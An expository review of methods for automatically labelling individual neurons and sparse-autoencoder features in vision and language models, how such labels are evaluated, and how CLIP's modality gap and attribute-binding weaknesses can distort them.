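A photograph contains many things a neuron might be responding to. Cropping removes some of them, but it also removes context. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) instead keep the whole image and cover it with an overlay that is most transparent over the patches where the neuron is most active.

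Xu and colleagues studied neurons in LLaVA 1.5, a generative vision-language model with 352,256 neurons in the layers concerned. They ran about 23,000 image-text pairs through the model and, for each neuron, gave GPT-4o five of the top 20 samples, those ranked 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17. The prompt began with eight worked examples. For neurons that also respond to text, it listed the words with their activations on a scale from 0 to 10. GPT-4o then wrote one sentence on what the neuron responds to, and did not revise it after a test.

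The shading can change the label. GPT-4o described the neuron as responding to indoor settings when given five plain photographs of rooms, but to lamps when given the same photographs with shading.

The prompt also states that each neuron looks for "some particular thing". This instruction is a text prior that encourages GPT-4o to find one theme even if the neuron is polysemantic and the five samples contain two themes.

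Xu and colleagues tested the sentences with Grounded SAM 2, a model that outlines whatever is described in a text prompt. They counted patches inside the outline as 1 and the rest as 0, then correlated these values with the real activations. For 800 neurons that respond mainly to images, the average simulation score was 0.160. This is low, partly because ones and zeros can't reproduce degrees of activation.

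For visual neurons, sentences written from five random samples scored 0.140, almost as high as those written from top-activating samples. The gap was much larger for neurons that respond mainly to text, where top-activating samples led to a score of 0.240 and random samples to 0.149. All the test samples also came from the top 20, so the scores don't measure how well either kind of sentence would describe weakly activating images.

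### Searching for a label in a loop

The chat models above write a label without feedback on how the neuron responds to it. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to search for a label by proposing a concept, receiving a score and trying again. The model's input is a list of concepts and the average activation each one produced, with no images.

To start the scoreboard, LINE passes 50 photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network. It enters the five classes with the highest average activation and five random ones. Each round then has four steps:

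1. Llama reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept.
2. Stable Diffusion XL, a newer version of the generator in Describe-and-Dissect, makes five images of it from different angles and in different lighting.
3. The network processes the images, and LINE records the neuron's activations a₁ to a₅.
4. The concept joins the scoreboard with the score (a₁ + … + a₅) / 5.

After ten rounds, LINE gives Llama the three best concepts, and Llama proposes a broader one that covers them. LINE scores this concept in the same way, and the concept with the highest score overall becomes the label.

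For one neuron, the starting entries included "pool table" and "dumbbell". Llama went on to propose "weightlifting", which scored higher than either. It summarised the entries as "table-based exercise", which covers more of them but activated the neuron less, so "weightlifting" remained the label. A search for the highest average activation will usually favour a narrow concept, because a broad one produces more varied images, some of which will activate the neuron only moderately.

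Zaigrajew and colleagues labelled 100 neurons in each of six networks. In their main test, new images generated for the LINE label activated the neuron more than control images 95% of the time, compared with 84% for CLIP-Dissect and 76% for Describe-and-Dissect. LINE has an advantage in this test because it selects labels by how strongly images from Stable Diffusion XL activate the neuron, and the test images come from the same generator. When LINE used a different generator, its score fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

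Llama wrote the winning label for only about a quarter of the neurons. For the rest, none of its labels beat the best ImageNet class on the starting board. Those classes may have been good labels, or ten rounds may have been too few. In a run of 20 rounds, Llama still found better labels after the tenth round, but there was little improvement after the fifteenth.

The starting entries also limit which concepts the search can find. Zaigrajew and colleagues describe a feature related to graduation clothes that LINE failed to find, partly because the ImageNet classes it started from were unrelated. With a polysemantic neuron, the search may pursue one concept and leave the others unexplored. A correct proposal can also fail if the image generator draws it badly.

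### Testing each hypothesis before keeping it

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, also generate images to test a label on the neuron, but they use the result to reject labels, not to improve them. Unlike the writing methods, their method, SIEVE, picks its labels from a word list with CLIP, as CLIP-Dissect does.

SIEVE first selects which neurons to label, keeping those whose 99th-percentile activation on the probing images is more than 10 times their median activation. If the 99th percentile is 6, a neuron with a median of 0.4 has a ratio of 15 and passes. With a median of 2, the ratio is only 3, so SIEVE leaves the neuron unlabelled on the assumption that it responds to too many things to have a clear function.

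For the neurons that pass, SIEVE takes the top 20 images and crops each to its most active region. It groups similar crops together, so that a polysemantic neuron can have several groups, and assigns each group the two concepts with the highest average CLIP similarity. A text-to-image generator then makes images of each concept. The activation rate is the share of them that exceed the neuron's top 1% threshold:

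activation rate = (generated images above the threshold) / (all generated images).

In Ji and colleagues' example, the top images for a neuron in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18 yield two hypotheses, "small round beards", with a rate of 0.26, and "curly dense coat", with a rate of 0.98. SIEVE therefore keeps only "curly dense coat".

Ji and colleagues treat the beard label as a mistake. It is the worse of the two labels, but beard images exceeded the threshold 26 times as often as the probing images, only 1% of which exceed it by definition. The neuron may respond to curly hair of any kind and more weakly to beards. A pass-or-fail rule can't distinguish a weaker response from an error by CLIP.

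SIEVE runs the check once. It computes the average activation rate over all the hypotheses, drops those below it and averages the rest. For a ResNet-50, this gave 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of the gap arises because dropping the low rates raises the average without improving any label. For example, four hypotheses with rates of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 average 0.55, but dropping the two below that average raises it to 0.85. Without the verification step, SIEVE reached 72.9%, which is the fairer comparison with CLIP-Dissect. Grouping the crops and leaving out the less selective neurons therefore seem to help even before SIEVE rejects any hypotheses.

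Ji and colleagues crop their images, as Dreyer and colleagues do, but Zaigrajew and colleagues doubt that cropping is a good idea. They blame the crops for some of Describe-and-Dissect's vaguer labels, such as "various perched creatures", because a small cut-out can be hard for a captioning model to recognise. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of cropping, so the disagreement remains open.

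### Several labels for one neuron

SIEVE splits one neuron's images into groups and names each group. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) aim for a similar result with neurons in language models, but they split the descriptions instead of the inputs.

NeuronScope collects the text passages that activate a neuron most and marks the words where it responds. GPT-4o writes several broad explanations of these passages. A second prompt splits them into single conditions, each of the form "This neuron activates when ...". NeuronScope embeds the conditions as vectors, clusters them and keeps the one nearest the centre of each cluster. Across the three models Liu and colleagues studied, a neuron had between 2.2 and 5.5 explanations on average, depending on the layer.

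NeuronScope's last stage is a loop much like LINE's. GPT-4o gets the earlier versions of an explanation with their scores and writes eight new ones, and NeuronScope keeps the best. The score is the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that a separate language model predicts from the explanation. Liu and colleagues capped the loop at five rounds because the scores had mostly levelled off by then.

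NeuronScope's refined explanations scored higher on average than its unrefined ones in all 12 layers tested, by between 0.05 and 0.10. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, refinement raised the average from 0.453 to 0.508. The loop can try 40 versions of each explanation and keeps the one that scores highest. Liu and colleagues' definitions suggest that the reported scores come from the same held-out passages that guide the loop. If so, some of the gain probably comes from picking the highest of many scores on those passages.

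One of NeuronScope's worked examples also shows how a mistake can survive every stage. The printed raw explanations contain activating words inside double curly braces, which appear to be marks that NeuronScope adds for GPT-4o. For one neuron that responds to program code, GPT-4o listed oddly placed double curly braces among the things that activate it, probably because it treated the marks as part of the text. The claim passed through splitting and clustering, and the resulting explanation still mentions the braces after refinement. GPT-4o had also suggested that the neuron responds to words about calculation, but none of the six final explanations includes this. Three of the six are about the "#" symbol or the start of a comment, and these look like versions of one condition rather than separate concepts.

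Clustering descriptions therefore can't reveal polysemanticity the way clustering a neuron's inputs might. Two clusters can come from one behaviour that GPT-4o described in two ways. If GPT-4o missed a behaviour in the passages, no cluster will contain it.

### Grouping neurons by their names

To find neurons that do similar things, Bai and colleagues compared the candidate labels of neurons in a network for satellite images. They embedded the labels and grouped neurons whose labels had an average similarity of at least 0.8. Large groups tended to have clear concepts, while neurons with vague labels often matched no others. When they removed the unmatched neurons, 59% of one layer, and retrained the final classifier, accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 71.6% for the full network. Removing the same share at random gave 70.0%, a difference they call fairly minor.

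*NeuronEye* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses groups of this kind in an add-on to a vision-language model. The add-on strengthens the parts of an image relevant to a question. NeuronEye trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's image patches and drops features that are active in fewer than three images. For each remaining feature, it finds the top-activating images and the most active patches in them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a chat model, gives these patches a short name. NeuronEye then embeds the names as text and clusters them into 64 groups, such as "human" and "apparel".

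NeuronEye clusters features using only their names, so an error in a name becomes an error in the grouping. Suppose a feature responds to black and white stripes, and its top patches all come from zebras. If Claude names it "zebra", NeuronEye will probably group it with the animals. A nearly identical feature whose top patches come from shirts might be named "striped fabric" and grouped with the clothes. Comparing the two features' activations would show that they belong together.

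The error can then spread. Claude also receives an inventory of the groups and marks which ones are relevant to each of several thousand training questions, and a small network learns from those marks which groups to select. If the stripe feature is grouped with the animals, a question about shirts won't strengthen it. Yan and colleagues checked about 20% of the marks by hand, but they were checking whether the groups were relevant to the questions, not whether each feature had the right name.

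The groups carry useful information. On CV-Bench, a set of questions about counting, depth and position in images, the unmodified Qwen2.5-VL model answered 78.5% correctly. It scored 80.9% with a version of NeuronEye that used the name-based groups, but only 78.6% when Yan and colleagues assigned features to groups at random, so the names must be right often enough to be useful. This is a weak test of any single name, because a group can work well even if many of its members are misplaced. On medical images, NeuronEye lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 63.1%, which Yan and colleagues attribute to having built the features and groups from everyday photographs.

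### Where weakly activating inputs drop out

All these methods remove weakly activating inputs before a model writes or chooses a label, though a few reintroduce some information about weak responses.

| Method | What the label is written or chosen from | Weak responses that still have an effect |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | Active regions of the top 15 images | None |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Captions of top images and crops | Low ranks of generated images, among each candidate's best five |
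| Hoang and colleagues | Images above a threshold that also resemble one another | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Five of the top 20 samples | Veiled patches inside those samples |
| LINE | Average activations for ten starting classes and all earlier proposals | Low scores of random classes and failed proposals |
| SIEVE | Crops from the top 20 images | The median, in deciding whether to label the neuron |
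| NeuronScope | Passages with high activations | Unmarked words inside those passages |
| NeuronEye | Most active patches of each feature's top images | None |

In NeuronEye, some weak responses are lost before the ranking. Its autoencoder keeps the 32 largest feature values for each patch and sets the rest to zero, so a feature recorded as inactive may have responded weakly. For example, a value of 0.5 is set to zero if 32 other features have higher values, but it is kept in a patch where fewer do.

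Veiled patches also don't show how a neuron behaves on weakly activating images. If a photograph shows a lamp on a veiled desk, GPT-4o can infer that the neuron doesn't respond to the desk, but not that it responds weakly to the moon in another photograph. NeuronScope's unmarked words have the same limitation, since they all come from passages that contain a strong response.

LINE comes closest to recording the middle of the activation range. If a neuron averages 8 on weightlifting, 3 on pool tables and 0.2 on beaches, the scoreboard can include all three averages, but the label names only weightlifting. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that combining several scoreboard entries into one description improves the results.

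They also argue that LINE's labels fit the full range of activations, not only the top. As evidence, they correlate a neuron's activations on real images with how well SigLIP matches each image to the label. LINE has the highest average correlation of the four methods they compare, but it is only 0.047, which accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in a neuron's activations. SigLIP's errors lower the correlation, so the labels may be somewhat better than it suggests, but it is very weak support for a claim about the whole range.

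LINE's lead over Describe-and-Dissect is also doubtful. Describe-and-Dissect averages 0.041 overall, but Zaigrajew and colleagues note that a bug in its original code affected its results on the two vision transformers. On the four ResNets alone, Describe-and-Dissect averages 0.058 and LINE averages 0.056.

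## Testing whether a label is right

LINE's labels did very well when Zaigrajew and colleagues tested them on generated images, but on real images the labels' correlation with activation was close to zero. The two results are consistent because the tests measure different things and cover different parts of the activation range.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that nearly all published tests compare two lists with one entry per image. The first list holds the neuron's activations, a_i. The second holds c_i, which is 1 if the label applies to image i, 0 if it doesn't, or a probability in between. Tests differ in which images they include, who or what supplies c_i, and which formula compares the lists. Many formulas also need a yes-or-no version of the activations, so they count the top few per cent as "active" and treat all other values alike.

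### People rating the top images

Asking people whether a label describes the top-activating images amounts to measuring recall, as Oikarinen and colleagues show:

recall = (active images that show the concept) / (all active images).

The "active" images here are the ten or fifteen that the raters see, so a label such as "object" would score close to 1 for most neurons.

The missing half is precision:

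precision = (active images that show the concept) / (all images that show the concept).

These definitions treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. Some studies instead treat the neuron as a detector of the concept, which swaps the two terms.

### Images made from the label

Measuring precision requires images that show the concept, whether or not they activate the neuron. Kopf and colleagues designed CoSy (2024) to get them from a text-to-image generator. The generator makes images from the label, the network processes them, and CoSy compares their activations with those for control images from an ordinary dataset. It has two scores. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the neuron more than the control image, with ties counted as half. A label unrelated to the neuron should score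 about 0.5. The other score is the normalised mean activation difference,

MAD = (mean for generated images − mean for control images) / (standard deviation for control images).

If the generated images average 6 and the control images average 1 with a standard deviation of 2, MAD is 2.5.

The control images usually cover the whole activation range, with most near the bottom. The generated images can fall anywhere in it. AUC depends only on the order of the values, so generated images with activations of 0.2 would get an AUC of 1 against controls that all had 0.1, even if the neuron's activation can reach 50. MAD takes size into account, but only relative to the spread of the controls.

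Other things that activate the neuron have little effect on either score. Suppose a polysemantic neuron responds to spider webs and, more strongly, to trains, and 100 of 10,000 control images show trains. If those 100 activate the neuron more than any generated image of a web does, and the other controls activate it less, the label "spider web" still has an AUC of 0.99, even though the neuron's top 100 real images all show trains.

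Studies of concept induction have examined this kind of error. Concept induction searches a large hierarchy of named classes for a description that covers the images that activate a neuron and excludes those that do not. To check the label, researchers collect new images of the labelled concept, called target images, and compare how often the neuron fires on them and on other images. In a 2026 study, a neuron labelled "field" fired on 94% of target images but also on 75% of non-target images.

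With those rates, knowing that the neuron fired says little about what the image shows. If 5% of a collection were fields, then among the images on which the neuron fired, the share of fields would be

(0.05 × 0.94) / (0.05 × 0.94 + 0.95 × 0.75) ≈ 6.2%,

only slightly higher than the 5% one would assume without looking at the neuron.

But firing rates don't measure how strongly a neuron fires. The neuron might respond strongly to fields and weakly to most other scenes, so "field" would describe its high activations well and its low ones badly. Or it might respond about equally to everything. Comparing the two rates again at a higher cut-off can distinguish these cases.

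### Simulation scores

A third kind of test uses real images from the whole activation range and has a model decide how far the label applies to each. Bills and colleagues introduced the idea for language models in 2023, with one language model predicting a neuron's activations from its label. For vision networks, an image-text embedding model such as SigLIP usually estimates the probability that the concept is present, and this estimate serves as the prediction. The simulation score is the correlation between the two lists over all n images,

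ρ = (1/n) Σ (a_i − ā)(c_i − c̄) / (σ_a σ_c),

where ā and c̄ are the means and σ_a and σ_c the standard deviations.

If every c_i is 0 or 1, the formula simplifies to

ρ = ((ā_c − ā) / σ_a) × √(p / (1 − p)),

where ā_c is the mean activation on images that show the concept and p is the share of such images. Every image affects the score through the mean and standard deviation. A label that also applies to many silent images has a lower ā_c. One that applies to only a few of the active images may have a high ā_c, but its small p holds the score down.

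A yes-or-no label makes the same prediction for every image without the concept, so it cannot explain why one such image has an activation of 0.5 and another has 0. Swapping their activations would not change the score. SigLIP's graded probabilities allow finer predictions, but they estimate how likely the concept is to be present, not how strongly the neuron should respond. A simulation score includes the low activations but does not test the label on them separately.

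### A label that is too broad and one that is too narrow

Suppose a neuron responds to pets, more strongly to dogs than to cats. (Oikarinen and colleagues use a simpler pet neuron that is either on or off.) The probing set has ten images. Three dogs produce activations of 10, 9 and 8, and three cats produce 6, 5 and 4. A horse, a cow, a car and a tree all produce 0.

The top three images are dogs, so raters who see only those would accept any of the labels "dog", "pet" and "animal". The other columns use all ten images and count every value above zero as active. IoU is the intersection over union from Network Dissection, applied here to whole images. AUC compares images that show the concept with those that do not.

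| Label | Fits the top three | Recall | Precision | IoU | AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 3 of 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| pet | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| animal | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

Recall does not distinguish "animal" from "pet", even over the full activation range, and precision and AUC do not distinguish "dog" from "pet". IoU and correlation are both highest for "pet".

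The correlation for "dog" is almost as high as for "pet" because the cats' activations are lower than the dogs'. If the cats produced activations of 3, 2 and 1 instead, the IoU scores would stay the same, but "dog" would have a correlation of 0.96 and "pet" 0.70, so correlation would favour the narrower label. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the label should cover the weak response to cats, which no formula can determine.

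### Two sanity checks

Oikarinen and colleagues designed two general checks for this kind of failure and applied them to 18 metrics. Both start from a label known to be right for a neuron and alter its c_i values. The missing labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability one half, to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the number of 1s has roughly doubled, to imitate a label that is too broad. A sound metric should give the altered values a lower score than the originals.

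They count a neuron as a success if the score falls by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a metric passes if it succeeds on over 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. They ran the tests on real neurons in eight settings, with both vision and language models, and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. The figures here are for the real neurons:

| Metric | Typical use | Notices missing labels | Notices extra labels | Result |
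|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | People rating top images | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Precision | Generated images | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| AUC, as in CoSy | Generated images | 52.8% | 100.0% | Fails |
| Mean activation difference | Generated images | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | Simulation for language models | 87.8% | 60.3% | Fails |
| IoU | Network Dissection | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
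| Correlation on uniformly sampled inputs | Simulation for vision models | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

Cosine similarity, the F1-score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve also pass. Plain accuracy and rank correlation fail both tests. WPMI, the type of score CLIP-Dissect uses to choose labels, passes only with some settings.

Most of the failures involve rare concepts. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show a concept, and a neuron has an activation of 1 for those ten and 0 for the rest. Removing five of the ten labels lowers AUC only from 1 to 0.99975, because the 9,990 images with zero activation far outnumber the five unlabelled ones. The correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71. Adding ten wrong labels instead lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.999 but halves IoU. For idealised neurons that activate on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall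 passes the extra labels test. Many real neurons are far more selective, and training pushes sparse-autoencoder features to be selective too.

Rarity also explains why correlation fails when half the sample is top-activating inputs and half is random. Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 of each. In the example above, 25 random images would include one of the ten wrongly labelled images only about 2.5% of the time. The other 25 are top-activating images, so the score behaves much like recall and favours labels that are too broad.

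Tests on generated images have the opposite bias, which is hard to remove. They count every control image as lacking the concept, although the control images for "dog" may well include dogs. AUC and the mean activation difference suit these tests because missing image labels barely change the scores. For the same reason, the scores barely change when the neuron's label is too narrow, so "black Labrador" can score as well as "dog" for a neuron that responds to all dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest combining precision from generated images with recall from human ratings, or having another model check every image for the concept, including the controls.

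Random errors may not represent the mistakes in real labels, since a label that is too narrow leaves out a coherent group, such as all the cats. Oikarinen and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the extra labels test with real broader classes instead of random additions, and they got essentially the same results.

They also compared the metrics on neurons whose function they already knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They scored every pairing of neuron and label with each metric and measured how consistently it ranked the right pairings above the wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation averaged 0.88, AUC 0.76, the mean activation difference 0.70 and recall 0.67. Precision, which fails the missing labels test, reached 0.80, close to the 0.81 for IoU, which passes both tests. A metric that fails a test can therefore still be useful for ranking labels, though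 its high scores are hard to interpret. Passing doesn't guarantee reliability either, since cosine similarity passes but can change considerably when the same constant is added to all of a neuron's activations.

### Crowdsourcing beyond the top images

Calculating the correlation requires knowing whether the concept is present in images from the whole activation range, and asking people is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Beyond Top Activations* that having people check 50,000 images for one neuron and one label would cost about $600. They reduce the cost by choosing images more carefully and making better use of the answers.

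If only 50 of the 50,000 images show a concept, a random sample of 180 will usually contain none of them. The sampling method therefore favours images expected to contribute most to the correlation. For each image, it multiplies the neuron's activation by SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept is present, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. An image's chance of being drawn increases with the absolute value of this product.

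For a concept this rare, an image that shows it lies about 32 standard deviations above the mean on the second quantity. If the image also activates the neuron 5 standard deviations above average, the product is about 158. If the activation is slightly below average, at −0.2, the product is about −6, which is still far larger in magnitude than for an ordinary image on which the neuron is silent. Raters therefore see some images that match the label but barely activate the neuron. A test of top images never includes these.

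SigLIP can miss a concept, so the method mixes in uniform sampling:

q(x) = 0.8 × q_SigLIP(x) + 0.2 × p(x),

where p(x) is 1/50,000 for every image. Of 180 draws, about 36 come from the uniform part. Each answer then receives a weight of p(x)/q(x), so an image drawn 100 times as often as under uniform sampling counts for a hundredth as much. This prevents the choice of images from biasing the estimate. The method needs roughly 13 times fewer images than uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

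Raters also make mistakes. In a trial on ten neurons, where ImageNet's class labels gave the right answers, they were wrong about 23% of the time. With a rare concept, false alarms at that rate would far outnumber the true cases. Instead of taking a majority vote, the researchers use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present from the ratings R and a prior probability π:

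P(present | R) = P(R | present) π / [P(R | present) π + P(R | absent)(1 − π)].

Suppose two of three raters say yes and the prior π is 0.05. The numerator is 0.77² × 0.23 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0068, and the second term in the denominator is 0.23² × 0.77 × 0.95 ≈ 0.0387. The probability that the concept is present is about 0.15, although a majority vote would record it as present. If all three raters say yes, the probability rises to only 0.66. The prior can be the same for every image, as here, or it can be SigLIP's estimate for that image.

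Together the two techniques reduced the cost of the main study from about $90,000 to $2,160. The study tested labels from five methods for 100 neurons in a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of a vision transformer. Three raters judged each of 180 images per label. The reported saving is 40-fold, down from 150-fold in the 2025 version of the work, in which Oikarinen and colleagues estimated the rater error at 13% based on five neurons. The later study used twice as many images per label and added a third rater.

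Linear Explanations, which fits a weighted sum of concepts to all of a neuron's activations, came first, though here it could use only one concept per neuron. CLIP-Dissect came second on average, followed by INVERT, which searches for dataset classes with a high AUC. MAIA, a language-model agent that runs its own experiments on a neuron, came fourth, and Describe-and-Dissect came last.

Describe-and-Dissect had clearly beaten CLIP-Dissect when Bai and colleagues showed raters only the top-activating images. Oikarinen and colleagues explain the reversal by noting that a detailed description of the top ten images can be accurate for those images but too narrow for the rest, which fits the sanity checks. They add that methods built on language models vary more in quality from neuron to neuron. The comparison between the two studies isn't exact, because Oikarinen and colleagues replaced the GPT-3.5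 Turbo in Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1 8B.

Even the best method averaged a correlation of only about 0.2, which accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in activation. A few highly selective neurons in the vision transformer, such as one that seemed to respond only to ibexes and mountain goats, had correlations above 0.5. No neuron in the ResNet-50 had a correlation that high, probably because its neurons are active on more images and are more often polysemantic.

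### One image-text model judging another

The winning version of Linear Explanations uses SigLIP to choose labels, and the automated simulation test uses the same model to score them. If SigLIP classifies wicker chairs as baskets, a neuron that responds to wicker might be labeled "basket", and the label might then score well because SigLIP detects baskets in the same pictures. The problem is milder for CLIP-Dissect's labels because CLIP is a different model, but both models learned from images paired with text from the internet.

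The automated scores roughly indicate the size of the effect. A second version of Linear Explanations chooses its labels using ImageNet's class annotations instead of SigLIP. On the ResNet-50, the SigLIP version scored 0.241, CLIP-Dissect 0.190 and the annotation version 0.179, so Linear Explanations beat CLIP-Dissect only when SigLIP chose the labels. On the vision transformer, the annotation version scored 0.270, well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.185. The two versions also draw on different concept sets, which could explain part of the gap.

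The researchers describe human evaluation of the images as the gold standard, but their main results use SigLIP's estimates as the prior, and a confident prior can outweigh the raters. If SigLIP gives a concept a probability of 0.001, three raters all saying yes raises it only to about 0.04.

When every image gets the same prior, SigLIP still affects which images people see, but not how their answers are combined. Linear Explanations still came first in both networks, but by much less. On the vision transformer, its lead over CLIP-Dissect was 0.088 with SigLIP's prior and 0.008 without it, well within the margin of error. On the ResNet-50, the lead was also not statistically significant. The ratings therefore give only weak evidence that Linear Explanations is better than CLIP-Dissect, although its lead over INVERT, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect remained significant in both networks.

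Another reply is that SigLIP is accurate enough for the purpose. In the trial with known answers, *Beyond Top Activations* reports that evaluating with SigLIP alone gave an error about 15% higher than the human study did. The ten neurons in that trial had clear labels taken from ImageNet's classes and broader categories, such as "lizard", and SigLIP recognises everyday objects and animals well. The result is weaker evidence of its accuracy on textures, shapes or mixtures of concepts, for which a mistaken label is probably more likely. Replacing SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, as the prior left the ranking of methods largely unchanged, but two models with such similar training may make the same errors.

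A test that doesn't use an image-text model as judge gives firmer support for the ranking. For each class in a new dataset, the researchers found the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name, then used the dataset's own annotations to measure how well the neuron's activation picked out images of that class. Linear Explanations came first on all three datasets, but on Places365, a set of scene photographs, it beat CLIP-Dissect by only 0.727 to 0.726. Labels score well on this test if they help someone find a useful neuron, so the results can support the ranking but don't show that any label describes the whole activation range.

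Tests on generated images avoid a model's judgement in another way, because the score comes from the neuron's response. But they depend on the image generator drawing what the label means. If it draws every basket in wicker, the label "basket" will pass for a neuron that responds to wicker.

A low score is hard to interpret even with a perfect judge, because the neuron may not correspond to anything a short phrase can express. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) argue that scoring a language model's sparse-autoencoder features through written labels mixes up how interpretable a feature is with how well one model wrote the label and another applied it. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) avoided labels in an earlier experiment on vision networks. They showed people examples of a neuron's highest- and lowest-activating images, then asked them which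 new images would activate it strongly. If people can do this for a neuron whose label scores badly, the problem is probably the label or the model applying it.

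## Where the vision-language model and the neuron disagree

A neuron's label depends on both the network that contains the neuron and the vision-language model that processes its images, so a wrong label may come from the vision-language model's errors rather than the neuron's behavior.

Such errors may occur because image and text vectors match badly, even for simple pictures. The labelling model may also have been trained on different images from the network under study, and so fail to detect the property the neuron responds to. The candidate labels may not include the right word, or no short phrase may describe the property. The model may also name the most prominent thing in a picture while the neuron responds to something else in it.

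### The modality gap

CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of their shared vector space, even though its training pulls each image towards its own caption. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) called this separation the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They passed 5,000 photographs and their captions through CLIP and found that the centres of the two groups were 0.82 apart, in a space where every vector has length one.

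Part of the gap between image and text vectors exists before training. An untrained network maps all its inputs to vectors that point in nearly the same direction. In a ResNet with random weights, the vectors for two images had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Each random start produces a different narrow cone of vectors, and CLIP has separate encoders for images and texts, so their vectors begin apart. Training then keeps them apart. When Liang and colleagues trained a CLIP model from an ordinary start, the gap went from 1.19 to 1.30. When they first rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors, the gap started at 0.04 and grew to 0.75.

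Researchers disagree about what causes the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) attributes it to contrastive training itself, because the gap still appeared in an idealised simulation that excluded the causes proposed in earlier work. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) instead attributes it to an imbalance of information, since a picture contains far more than its caption mentions. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as pronounced in many CLIP-type models.

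For neuron labels, the gap matters less than its size suggests. Let m be the average text vector for a word list, so that word t has the vector T_t = m + r_t. For an image vector I,

I · T_t = I · m + I · r_t.

The first term is the same for every word, so it cannot change which word ranks first, no matter how far the text embeddings are from the image embeddings. It also cancels when CLIP-Dissect turns similarities into probabilities. But it raises or lowers all the similarities together, which affects any method that leaves a neuron unlabelled when its best cosine falls below a fixed cut-off.

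The second term can contain a bias towards particular words. If n is the average image vector and I = n + s, then

I · r_t = n · r_t + s · r_t,

and n · r_t is a bonus or penalty that word t receives for every image. Suppose "web" fits a picture slightly better than "pattern", with values of 0.06 and 0.05 for s · r_t. If "pattern" also has a fixed bonus of 0.02 and "web" has none, "pattern" wins. CLIP-Dissect's penalty for words that fit many neurons works against such a bonus. SemanticLens subtracts the same baseline from every word, which leaves the bonus in place.

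Closing the gap may not help. When Liang and colleagues shifted the two groups of vectors closer together or further apart, the best shift improved CLIP's accuracy on five classification tasks by 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points. The best shift widened the gap for three tasks and narrowed it for two. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two attempts to narrow the gap after training that showed performance could fall. *Two Effects, One Trigger* concludes that other factors usually affect performance more than the gap does.

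### Which attribute belongs to which object

CLIP can recognise that a picture contains orange, blue, a square and a triangle, and still fail to match the colours with the shapes. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested this in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* by giving CLIP an image of two objects and two captions, one correct and one with the attributes swapped. CLIP did little better at picking the correct caption than it would have by guessing.

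They then looked for the missing information in the image vectors and text vectors separately. For every object, they trained one linear classifier to predict its attribute from the image vector and another to predict it from the text vector. The test images contained only object-attribute combinations that the classifiers had not seen in training.

| Artificial test images | Correct caption chosen (chance is 0.50) | Attribute read from image vector | Attribute read from text vector | Chance for the classifiers |
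|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple coloured shapes) | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, with attributes independent of position) | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

Both vectors therefore record which attribute goes with which object, but the comparison between them loses that information. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise attributes without connecting them to objects. Classifiers reached 0.66 on the image vectors from these encoders and 0.85 on the text vectors, so the evidence is clearer for images than for text.

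A single linear layer recovers part of the information lost when image and text vectors are compared. Koishigarina and colleagues multiply the text vectors by a matrix A, trained with captions whose attributes they swapped, and report significant gains on three benchmarks of real photographs. In a method such as CLIP-Dissect, this would mean replacing I · T_t with I · (A T_t), without changing the image vectors.

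Binding matters only for labels of more than one word, so simple word lists may have an unexpected advantage. Suppose a neuron responds to blue cylinders and its top-activating images also contain red cubes. CLIP may then score "red cylinder" about as high as "blue cylinder". More varied images would help rule out "red", but CLIP might still not distinguish this neuron from one that responds to any scene with a cylinder and something blue in it. Mask-based methods avoid the problem because "blue AND cylinder" covers only pixels that belong to both concepts.

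### Scores that follow the object's name

Captions of zebra photos tend to mention the zebra but not its stripes. A model that learns from captions therefore gets more training on objects than on their properties, and *Two Effects, One Trigger* confirms that models like CLIP are biased towards objects. It traces both this bias and the modality gap to an imbalance of information between images and captions.

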